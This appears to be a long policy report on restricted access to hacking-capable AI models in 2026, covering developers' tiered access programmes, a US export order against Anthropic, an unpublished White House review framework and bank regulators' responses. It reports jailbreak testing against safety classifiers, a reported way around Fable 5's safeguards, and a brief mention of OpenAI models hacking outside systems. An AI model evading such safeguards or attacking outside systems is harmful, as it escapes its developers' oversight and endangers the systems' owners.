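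If both of these claims hold, there is a period in which only the chosen defenders have the ability. They have to use that time to find flaws, write and test patches, and get people to install them. This is the weakest part of the argument, because AI has sped up finding flaws much more than patching them. Software makers can't skip the testing, because a faulty update can cause widespread disruption, as CrowdStrike's did at airports around the world in 2024. The Verizon study also found that many organisations fix critical flaws late or never.

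The argument for starting with a few defenders also depends on some defenders protecting many others. Apple and the Linux Foundation do, because their fixes reach everyone who installs an update. Another reason to keep the group small is that each new member is someone else an attacker could steal access from.

Giving access to the big software makers first leaves some gaps, however. Schneier and Lie note that language models do best on code that resembles their training data, such as browsers, the Linux kernel and popular open-source projects. Industrial controllers, medical devices and the software of regional banks are less familiar. Mythos Preview might find little there on its own, but an attacker who knows the field might use it effectively. Schneier and Lie therefore wanted access for specialists such as control engineers and researchers in medical device security.

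The June expansion partly achieved this by adding utilities and health care. But Ee and Kraprayoon doubt that access alone would help a typical hospital or port, which often has old systems and too few security staff. Security companies have little reason to build products for such customers. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want a government-backed programme modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the US effort that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. It would decide who needs help first, turn the models into tools that work in a hospital's network, and send engineers to install them. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, also calls the developers' programmes important but limited, and asks the federal government to take the lead.

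Ee and Kraprayoon admit that restricting access delays the benefits of new models, makes developers' claims harder to check, and divides organisations into those with access and those without. The R Street Institute, another think tank, argues that there is a better strategy than rationing the best tools, because defence still depends on finding and patching flaws. Both sides agree that patching matters most, but they disagree about whether a head start leads to enough of it to outweigh the drawbacks. That depends on how many flaws the early partners managed to fix.

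### One model in two forms

Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing had only about 200 members. A week later, on 9 June, the company began offering the same underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 had its cyber safeguards lifted and went to Glasswing partners as an upgrade from Mythos Preview.

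OpenAI had taken a similar approach since April, offering a widely available model with strong safeguards and a more permissive version for approved defenders. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said this would let more organisations, such as local water utilities, use advanced AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026).

Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5 for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, or attempts to copy the model. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The company deliberately made the classifiers overcautious, so they also caught some harmless requests.

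A criminal had to steal a partner's access to misuse Mythos Preview, but since the split, anyone can open a Fable account and try to trick the classifiers. In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in Anthropic's bug bounty found no universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, though AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such tricks, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people in time. To help with this, it began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days.

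A US export order interrupted both products later in June, and Anthropic restored them afterwards.

In August Anthropic began offering some of the restricted model's abilities without direct access to it. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that misuse is most likely when someone can type instructions to the model, and much less likely when they receive only a finished patch or a security alert. Customers on its Enterprise plan could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. They received a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but could not ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic also began working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products. It set up a fund with $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers.

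In June, OpenAI started a partner programme that let vetted security vendors use GPT-5.5 in the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). This could help smaller organisations more than inviting more organisations to use the model directly, since smaller ones already buy their security from such vendors. But a list of an organisation's security flaws is valuable to an attacker even without the exploits, so vendors still have to guard the results.

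Fable and Mythos reached version 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic also cut Fable's price by a fifth, to $8 for a million tokens of input and $40 for a million of output. Security teams apply for Mythos 5.2 through the programme that also lifts safeguards on other Claude models.

By then, strong hacking ability was no longer confined to one secret model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity benchmark with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.1 had scored 61.7%, and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. An approved organisation therefore gains a lot just from having the safeguards on an ordinary model lifted.

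### Applying for access

Since 6 October, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software and confirming reported flaws. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and exploit development. Specialized Access, the highest tier, is for the few teams that test systems such as power grids or the networks that move money between banks. Running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify an organisation for Specialized Access, and Anthropic recommends Defense Access to most operators. Members of Glasswing moved into Specialized Access without a new review for current models.

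OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers, Blue and Red, since August. OpenAI's safeguards have two layers. Filters screen requests, and the model itself has learned to refuse some of them. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue removed the filters but left the model's refusals. In OpenAI's tests, the model completed 1.5% of requests for advanced attacks, such as getting around a login, for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model for Red users, completed 95.0%. Blue can help a team that analyses malicious software, but it does little for one that needs to prove a flaw is exploitable.

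Blue has given its users less extra access as the models have improved. They still face fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but on GPT-6.2 Astra, the model OpenAI rates as Critical, they face the same safeguards as everyone else. Red users need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

In July, Google held back its own cyber model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, and at first published neither prices nor selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). In September it launched the Fairwind Program around a newer version, with more than 650 partners. The program prioritizes governments, operators of critical infrastructure, and technology platforms whose software many others use, according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026).

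| Programme and tier | Who qualifies | How the developer checks applicants | What it unlocks | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, individual researchers | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie; registration details for organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Can reapply after seven days |
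| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Testing firms and in-house teams, up to 75 users | Also asks for proof such as professional certificates, credit for a published flaw or a test report | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Can reapply after seven days; keeps any lower tier |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Teams with authority to test critical systems, up to 25 users | In-depth review together with the US government | Attack tests on critical infrastructure and the most severe techniques | Can reapply after seven days; keeps any lower tier |
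| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults on an eligible paid plan, companies, governments | Identity check and hardware security key for individuals; separate review for organisations | Fewer refusals on some models | Sometimes another attempt; support staff cannot override a decision |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Review of the organisation | Fewer refusals on more models, and GPT-5.6-Cyber | No appeal described |
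| Google, Fairwind | Governments, infrastructure operators, technology platforms and security partners | Background check on security history and ethical record | Gemini for cyber, for authorised attack simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis | No appeal described |

Anthropic has published the most about its criteria. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates, and a recent client reference, contract or test report. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also gives general reasons for refusals. The company considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, so an honest hospital supplier could be refused because of the country it is in. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve armies, intelligence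 agencies or the police.

OpenAI's criteria are vaguer. They include the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and OpenAI warns that buying its services does not guarantee approval. But under an agreement that began on 1 October, OpenAI is to approve every verified federal, state, local and tribal government entity in the United States for Blue and charge them half price. These entities could include city-run water utilities.

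None of the three describes an appeal to anyone outside the company. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's support staff cannot explain the checks behind a failed verification. The company once removed some individual Blue users because of a technical fault in its process. OpenAI says it apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

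Explaining each refusal would show impostors what to fix before their next attempt, which gives developers a reason to say little. They could still let an independent reviewer see the reasons in confidence.

After approval, developers can't fully see how carefully an organisation guards its access, which is the problem of hidden action. Anthropic enforces some rules through its software. If a Red Team customer on its developer platform exceeds the limit on users, the whole organisation loses that access until it is back within the limit. For other rules, such as background checks on staff, Anthropic relies largely on what applicants say. Customers must also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* requires partners to track which employees use the model and forbids them to share or resell access.

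### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

Two days after Glasswing's launch, Rob Thomas, who heads IBM's software business, criticised the thinking behind it in *Open Source, After Mythos* (Thomas, 2026). He called restricted access an understandable instinct, but argued that once many others depend on a company's technology, its security "improves more often through scrutiny than through concealment", because no single company can foresee every way it might fail. He also warned against letting only a few companies understand such models. IBM has a commercial interest in this argument, since it owns Red Hat and sells a lot of open-source software.

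The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that ever-tighter restrictions leave users with less power, and that strengthening systems and supporting openness would be better for both security and democracy.

Thomas's argument works better as a case for letting more outsiders test the model than for letting everyone run it, because the comparison with open-source software is limited. People who read open code can repair the flaws they find, though Copy Fail still went unnoticed for nine years. Studying an open-weight model's parameters would not fix flaws in Linux, and if the model can hack, people who download it may use it to do so.

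Schneier and Lie propose independent audits, compulsory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academics. Anthropic could do all of this without releasing Mythos Preview to the public. It reported that security contractors checked 198 of the model's findings and agreed with its severity rating 89% of the time. But it did not say how often the model's unfiltered output raised false alarms, so outsiders could not tell how typical the successes were. AISI's tests have since supplied some of the missing evidence. The security company Aisle also reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models. This suggests that restricting Mythos Preview held back less capability than it appeared to, although a flaw is easier to find once someone has announced where it is.

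IBM announced on 19 May that it had joined Glasswing. Thomas now said that the collaboration "makes the entire ecosystem stronger" (quoted in Stocktwits' *IBM Is The Newest Member Of Project Glasswing*) and that IBM was contributing fixes to open-source projects. He may still believe that such models need more scrutiny, but a large software company that stayed out on principle would have left its customers exposed to flaws that the model could have found. Oxide, a computer maker that publishes all the software it writes for others to inspect, also joined and used Mythos 5 to search its own code for flaws.

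## How the US government came to influence releases

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google wrote their own rules for restricted access. From June 2026, the US government also influenced when they released models and who got access first. It did this through a voluntary review, an export order and at least one informal request. Congress had passed no law specifically about releasing frontier models.

### Executive Order 14409

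President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and to work with AI developers to design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers where they think it appropriate.

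A developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect its trade secrets and guard against leaks. The developer and the government can also choose together which trusted partners get the model early, partly to make critical infrastructure more secure.

The 30 days come before the release to those partners. Some press reports describe them as the 30 days before public release, which can be much later. With Mythos Preview, for example, the government's 30 days would have come before the partners began using it in March.

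An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Thirty days is probably enough to measure hacking ability, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. But it leaves little time to fix the flaws the model finds, because organisations install patches slowly. Most repairs would have to wait for the partner stage or later.

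Section 2 of the order, on defence, gave the Treasury 30 days to form a vulnerability clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and other officials. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws so that teams don't interfere with each other, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which patches should go out first. In principle, this could combine developers' knowledge of flaws with operators' knowledge of their own systems. The order also told CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

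The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model and provides no new money. It adds that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and that the clearinghouse could become a target for hackers. If a major developer declined to take part, the government would have no early view of its models.

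Three days after the order, Trump directed the national security agencies to work with industry to give agency staff wide access to the most advanced models. The government would therefore be reviewing models it also wanted to use.

Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer covers only that section, so it does not limit officials' powers under other laws. The order also gives nobody a right to sue the government over it. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those other laws against Anthropic.

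### The export order against Anthropic

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this applied worldwide and even to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. (US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export.)

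Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. This is plausible because an online account may show a company's billing address but not the nationality of each employee who logs in. Chip exporters have an easier job because they know where they are shipping their chips.

According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, a US company had told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Someone using it could have accessed the models' hacking abilities, including finding zero-days and writing exploits for them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the weaknesses were minor and that other AI models had them too. Anthropic had never claimed that Fable's safeguards would stop everything. The government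 did not publish the letter or its reasons.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence. It also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. It did not mention an exemption for Fable 5, so the model with fewer safeguards became available again first. That makes sense if officials were mainly worried about strangers getting around the safeguards. Mythos 5 was going to a known group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, whereas Fable 5 was open to anyone with an account.

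The department withdrew the order on 30 June, 18 days after the first letter. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models returned to the market.

### The legal doubts

The first letter was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports from then on. Export controls usually work through published rules, so a company can look up whether its product needs a licence for a given destination. Just Security notes that the department has often used is-informed letters to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular Chinese buyers, and that public rules often follow. This letter was broader than any seen before, covering every foreign national in the world,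 including those living in the United States.

The department relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

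Mayer Brown doubts that either power extends this far. The law covers "technology", defined as information needed to develop, produce or use another product, and the letter did not identify that product. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered only a model's parameters.

It was also unclear whether the department could control the use of these models from abroad, because the parameters stay on the developer's servers when a foreign customer types a request and gets an answer. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June, the department had said that using software remotely in this way was not an export. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The bill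 would be largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

The military intelligence rule also concerns particular countries, but the letter applied equally to Canadians and Russians. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its legal authority. The letter's withdrawal may leave the court with little to decide. If so, the same questions would come up again with the next letter.

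The government has a reasonable policy argument. If a model can write a working exploit, a foreign intelligence service can benefit from its answer without stealing the parameters, and a rule that protected only the parameters would not prevent this. That is a good reason for Congress to extend the law, but a weaker reason to interpret existing law as already granting the power.

Other developers also learn very little from a private letter. They could see that Anthropic had lost two products within three days of launching them, but not which weakness the department had objected to or whether their own models shared it. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a control listing the technical features that worry it. Just Security adds that the secrecy encouraged people to suspect a grudge, because the Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February.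 Publishing the reasons could have confirmed or dispelled that suspicion.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Anthropic got its partial clearance, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it gave access only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future models.

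Officials cleared the model for a broad launch by 8 July, and OpenAI released it the next day, after a 13-day delay. On 21 July, Google said it too had given the government early access to a model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, as Forlini reports.

No reported letter or licence requirement forced OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market for two weeks, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

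### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary review framework by its deadline of 1 August. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed this but did not say what the framework contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the White House also would not say who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with selected companies and told them that the White House would not publish it.

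OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies at the White House that day. Forlini was told that some smaller companies also attended, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a report that officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Both accounts may be right, since one source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself.

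Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. They told reporters that it covers a model only if the model is closed (the developer does not release the parameters), has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a risk to national security. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The classified test might clarify both terms, but a developer without access to it would have to guess.

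Companies should reportedly submit a model when it is almost ready to launch, and officials from several agencies will review it. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and the developer's employees have limited access. Nolan points out that the limit on employee access touches on a known blind spot, companies' internal use of unreleased models. But it would not have helped with the intrusion at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's model was a research prototype with no launch-ready version to submit.

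The White House's AI vetting framework reportedly exempts open-source and open-weight models regardless of price, though they tend to be cheaper (*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). It also explicitly does not restrict open models after their release.

The exemption leaves the Chinese models that worry the US government, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, outside the review, though a voluntary American review was never likely to reach them. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a source who said companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", which a Chinese developer has little reason to care about. The government can still test an open-weight model once it has access, as CAISI did with Kimi K3, but it has no equivalent way to delay the release.

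The exemption could help or hurt American developers of open models. They avoid a month of review, which helps them catch up with the leaders. But Nolan reports that some fear customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Some were unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

Secrecy may also keep companies that officials did not brief from volunteering, because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that policymakers, researchers and US allies outside the process also have to guess how it works.

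In early September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right, led by the nonprofits Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. It had not been published by 10 September (CBS News, 2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Nothing suggests that the White House has released it since.

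### Whether this is licensing in fact

Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the review is voluntary in name only. In the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), he writes that the administration's steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. He says the administration now sets the standards that a model has to meet, influences who gets it early and decides when the public can have it. He sees the order against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later model.

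Some critics on the right agree with him. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". He expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's rules, which Trump had repealed, saying they held back innovation.

An ordinary licensing system, such as the one for new medicines, makes a useful comparison.

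| | Ordinary licensing | AI releases in the US since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to apply | Set by law | None under the executive order |
| Criteria | Published | A classified test and an unpublished framework |
| Time limit | Often set in advance | Up to 30 days for the review; none for an export order |
| Refusal | A formal decision with reasons | An informal request to wait, or an export order |
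| Appeal | To a court or another authority | None in the executive order; a lawsuit against an export order |
| Open-weight models | Depends on the law | Reportedly exempt |

The American system formally requires less of developers than licensing would, but it could be harder on them in practice, because a company that applies for a licence at least knows the criteria and can challenge a refusal.

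Conner goes too far when he suggests that the administration was punishing companies for not complying. The framework did not exist yet on 12 June, so Anthropic could not have refused to join it. The order was reportedly a response to a specific way around the safeguards. Conner also acknowledges that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

However, a threat can influence companies even if nobody intended to make one. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI changed a planned launch at the government's request and waited for clearance before going ahead.

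The administration justifies its approach partly by its speed. Officials designed the review in two months, while Congress was still discussing drafts. Between April and November, the best models went from sometimes taking over AISI's weakly defended test network to beating its hardened one every time. A law that took two years to pass would have come too late to address this change. The order also presents voluntary cooperation as a way to improve security without heavy regulation, which the administration believes would slow American companies down.

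There is a good argument for keeping the test secret. If the government published the exact tasks, a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities officials feared most. But this does not justify hiding the rest, and the order classifies only the test. Officials could publish how long a review takes, who conducts it, how they choose trusted partners and what a company can do if it disagrees, without revealing any test questions. Forlini found it unclear whether the administration had security reasons for withholding the framework or did not want outside comment.

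The review is also voluntary in practice, at least to some extent. Developers of open models can ignore it, and the government has not kept the most capable closed models from the public. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November even though the company rated the model's hacking ability as Critical.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than Conner's. In the summer of 2026, a government request to wait had much of the force of a licence condition for the few companies with the most capable closed models. It is less clear whether this became a lasting system. The best test would be a developer that declined the review and launched anyway, but no such case is known.

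Secrecy also makes abuse harder to detect, because outsiders can't see the criteria for trusted partners or the government's requests. Conner imagines an administration that gives its own party's national committee early access to a model before an election and denies it to the other party, or that demands changes to a model's political answers before approving it. He offers no evidence that either has happened.

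### Proposals for a law

On 29 September, Trump tried industry self-regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that he called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed but called it only "a start".

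The accord is a moral commitment, so it is hard to enforce. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Board oversight might have caught this, but only if someone had told the board about the warnings. The accord leaves room for future laws, and several proposals were already under discussion.

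In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. The Congressional Research Service describes it as covering transparency, risk assessment and security testing of frontier models. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework the same week. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines that blueprint provision by provision. Trahan later co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put a civilian agency in charge. She argued that AI oversight belongs where people can see and question it, not "buried inside the national security apparatus".

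Moving the work to a civilian agency would make it easier for Congress and the public to follow, but the agency would still need to keep secrets because it would handle hacking tests and details of unpatched flaws. It would probably also depend on the NSA for some of its expertise.

Conner wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, provided that the government discloses the restriction and the developer can challenge it in court. Congress might also be able to overrule the decision. He would apply the same protections to open-weight models. Under such a law, the government could still have acted against Fable 5 within days, but it would have had to disclose what it had done, and Anthropic would have had a clear way to challenge it in court.

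Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His plan would require frontier developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their labs. The government could block training it considered too risky. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

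The plan covers a stage that the voluntary review largely misses. The review concerns models that are about to leave the company, whereas evaluators inside a lab could examine a prototype that the lab never intends to release, like the one in the Hugging Face intrusion. But the plan would require a much stronger government power than anything in Executive Order 14409. To block a training run, officials would have to judge a model that does not exist yet, relying on forecasts and on whatever the developer told them.

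Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The worry is fair, since a company as rich as Anthropic can pay for evaluators and withstand months of delay more easily than a smaller rival can, and Amodei is asking for rules that would bind his competitors.

But the plan would also bind Anthropic, which would be among the first companies to have a training run blocked. Congress could reduce the advantage to large companies by applying the rules only to the most capable models, so that smaller developers would face them only once they caught up. The charge of capture also fits the existing framework rather well, because the administration that Sacks advises showed the framework to the largest AI companies, while most of their smaller competitors learned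 about it from the press.

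## What financial regulators asked of banks

Financial supervisors can only get banks to prepare for AI models that can hack, since they do not decide which models developers release or who may use them. Their tools range from private meetings to binding rules for banks' technology suppliers. The lighter tools work within days but do not oblige anyone to act. The heavier ones take longer, but some let supervisors check what banks have told them.

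### The April meetings

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the chief executives of large American banks, including Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, to the Treasury in Washington. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Jamie Dimon of JPMorganChase, the only bank among Anthropic's named partners, could not attend.

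The administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the meeting was about systemic risk (the danger of trouble spreading through the financial system) and was unrelated to the court case.

Officials can arrange a meeting like this within a day and say things there that they would not publish. But they learn only what the executives choose to tell them, and they cannot compel anything. A meeting also excludes anyone not invited. Regulators class all the banks at the Treasury meeting as systemically important, and the press first reported the meeting three days later. *Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called such discussions "extremely beneficial" in a speech in May. She added that banks of all sizes were concerned about access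 to the model.

Other countries did much the same. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April. South Korea's financial regulator held an emergency session with industry groups, according to Retail Banker International. *Mythos impact* (Surabhi, 2026) reports that India's finance minister met bank chiefs on 23 April and asked them to secure their systems in advance. On 24 April, Japan's finance minister met the central bank governor, the heads of the three largest banks and the Tokyo Stock Exchange (FSA, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki*, 2026).

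Japan then turned its meeting into a standing group of 36 organisations. Its members included the Japanese units of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Okasaka in *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats*. This let Japanese officials and banks question the developers directly, though the developers also had products to sell to those banks.

Some security experts thought the alarm was overdone. Alex Stamos of the startup Corridor called Anthropic's framing a "marketing schtick", and the investor Ramez Naam saw a "relatively normal" release, according to American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model*. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett also played down the meeting, pointing out that the bankers were in town that day anyway. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expected the time for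 finding and fixing flaws to shrink drastically, but thought defenders had a chance to repair many hidden bugs.

The sceptics' doubts were reasonable in the first days, when nearly all the evidence came from Anthropic, but AISI's tests then confirmed a large jump in ability. The sceptics were right, however, that Mythos was not unique, so banks needed to prepare for other models too. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, told parliament on 5 May that GPT-5.5 already had comparable hacking abilities and was more widely available.

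Banks would also have lost fairly little if the alarm had been false, because officials mostly asked them to install patches faster, find out what software they were running and test their backups, which many of them needed to do anyway.

### Letters and guidance

On 29 April Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), emailed the heads of technology, security and risk at banks and insurers. It warned that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation" and attached a list of good practices.

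The public learned of the email in July, after Reuters obtained it through an access-to-information request. OSFI had blacked out parts of it, so its full advice is still unknown, according to *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* (Stanciuc, 2026). It would make sense for OSFI to hide a weakness it had seen at a particular bank, but keeping general advice on patching secret is harder to justify, since other countries published theirs.

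The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, made the most detailed demand. On 7 July its top supervisor wrote to the chief executive of each of these banks to ask for an action plan by 31 October, with named responsibilities, resources and dates (Buch, 2026, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*). The ECB's supervisory teams will discuss each plan with the bank and monitor its progress. The ECB will also compare all the plans and share its conclusions with the banks.

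The letter told banks to fix without delay the security weaknesses that supervisors had already found. Some of these were found in a 2024 stress test and were still open about two years later. The ECB also postponed its yearly technology questionnaire from September to February 2027 so that banks could concentrate on the urgent work. This was sensible, because the people who answer it are often needed for the repairs.

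The letter rests on binding EU rules, and the ECB can follow it with binding decisions and fines, though a letter like this is not itself a legal order. *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026) notes that it also applied to the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. These American banks therefore owed a European supervisor a written plan for AI-driven attacks. At the end of May, US regulators had still set no formal expectations on the subject (Pape, 2026).

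Unlike a letter of this kind, guidance explains how to meet existing duties and usually asks for no reply. The Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the UK Treasury issued a joint statement on 15 May, which the FCA published with a note that it was "not intended to introduce new expectations". Issuing guidance let the authorities act quickly, without the consultation that new rules would have needed. But without replies, they have to check later to learn whether firms followed the guidance. They can compel only what existing rules on operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep its important services running) require.

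The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, took a harder line. In an April letter to all of them, APRA (2026) threatened enforcement against firms that fail to manage AI risks. Most of the letter concerns firms' own use of AI and draws on a review of large firms in late 2025, before Mythos existed. The review found that staff were using AI tools outside approved controls and that few firms had tested how they would replace a critical AI supplier. Many boards lacked the technical knowledge to challenge management and relied too much on vendors' presentations.

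The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued technical advice to financial firms on 17 April, warning that access to hacking-capable AI models might not stay restricted, according to Waystone's *MAS Advisory on AI-Driven Threats* (2026). *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats* (Oh, 2026) reports that on 5 May Singapore's national cyber agency wrote to the boards of all operators of critical infrastructure and asked them to commission a review.

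The Reserve Bank of India sent its first advisory to commercial banks on 27 April and a second to payment companies, according to KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-accelerated cyber threats and related safeguards* (2026). Firms had until 30 June to submit an assessment of their gaps and a plan to close them, according to the newsletter All About Fintech. If that date is right, Indian banks had about nine weeks, while the ECB gave its banks nearly four months.

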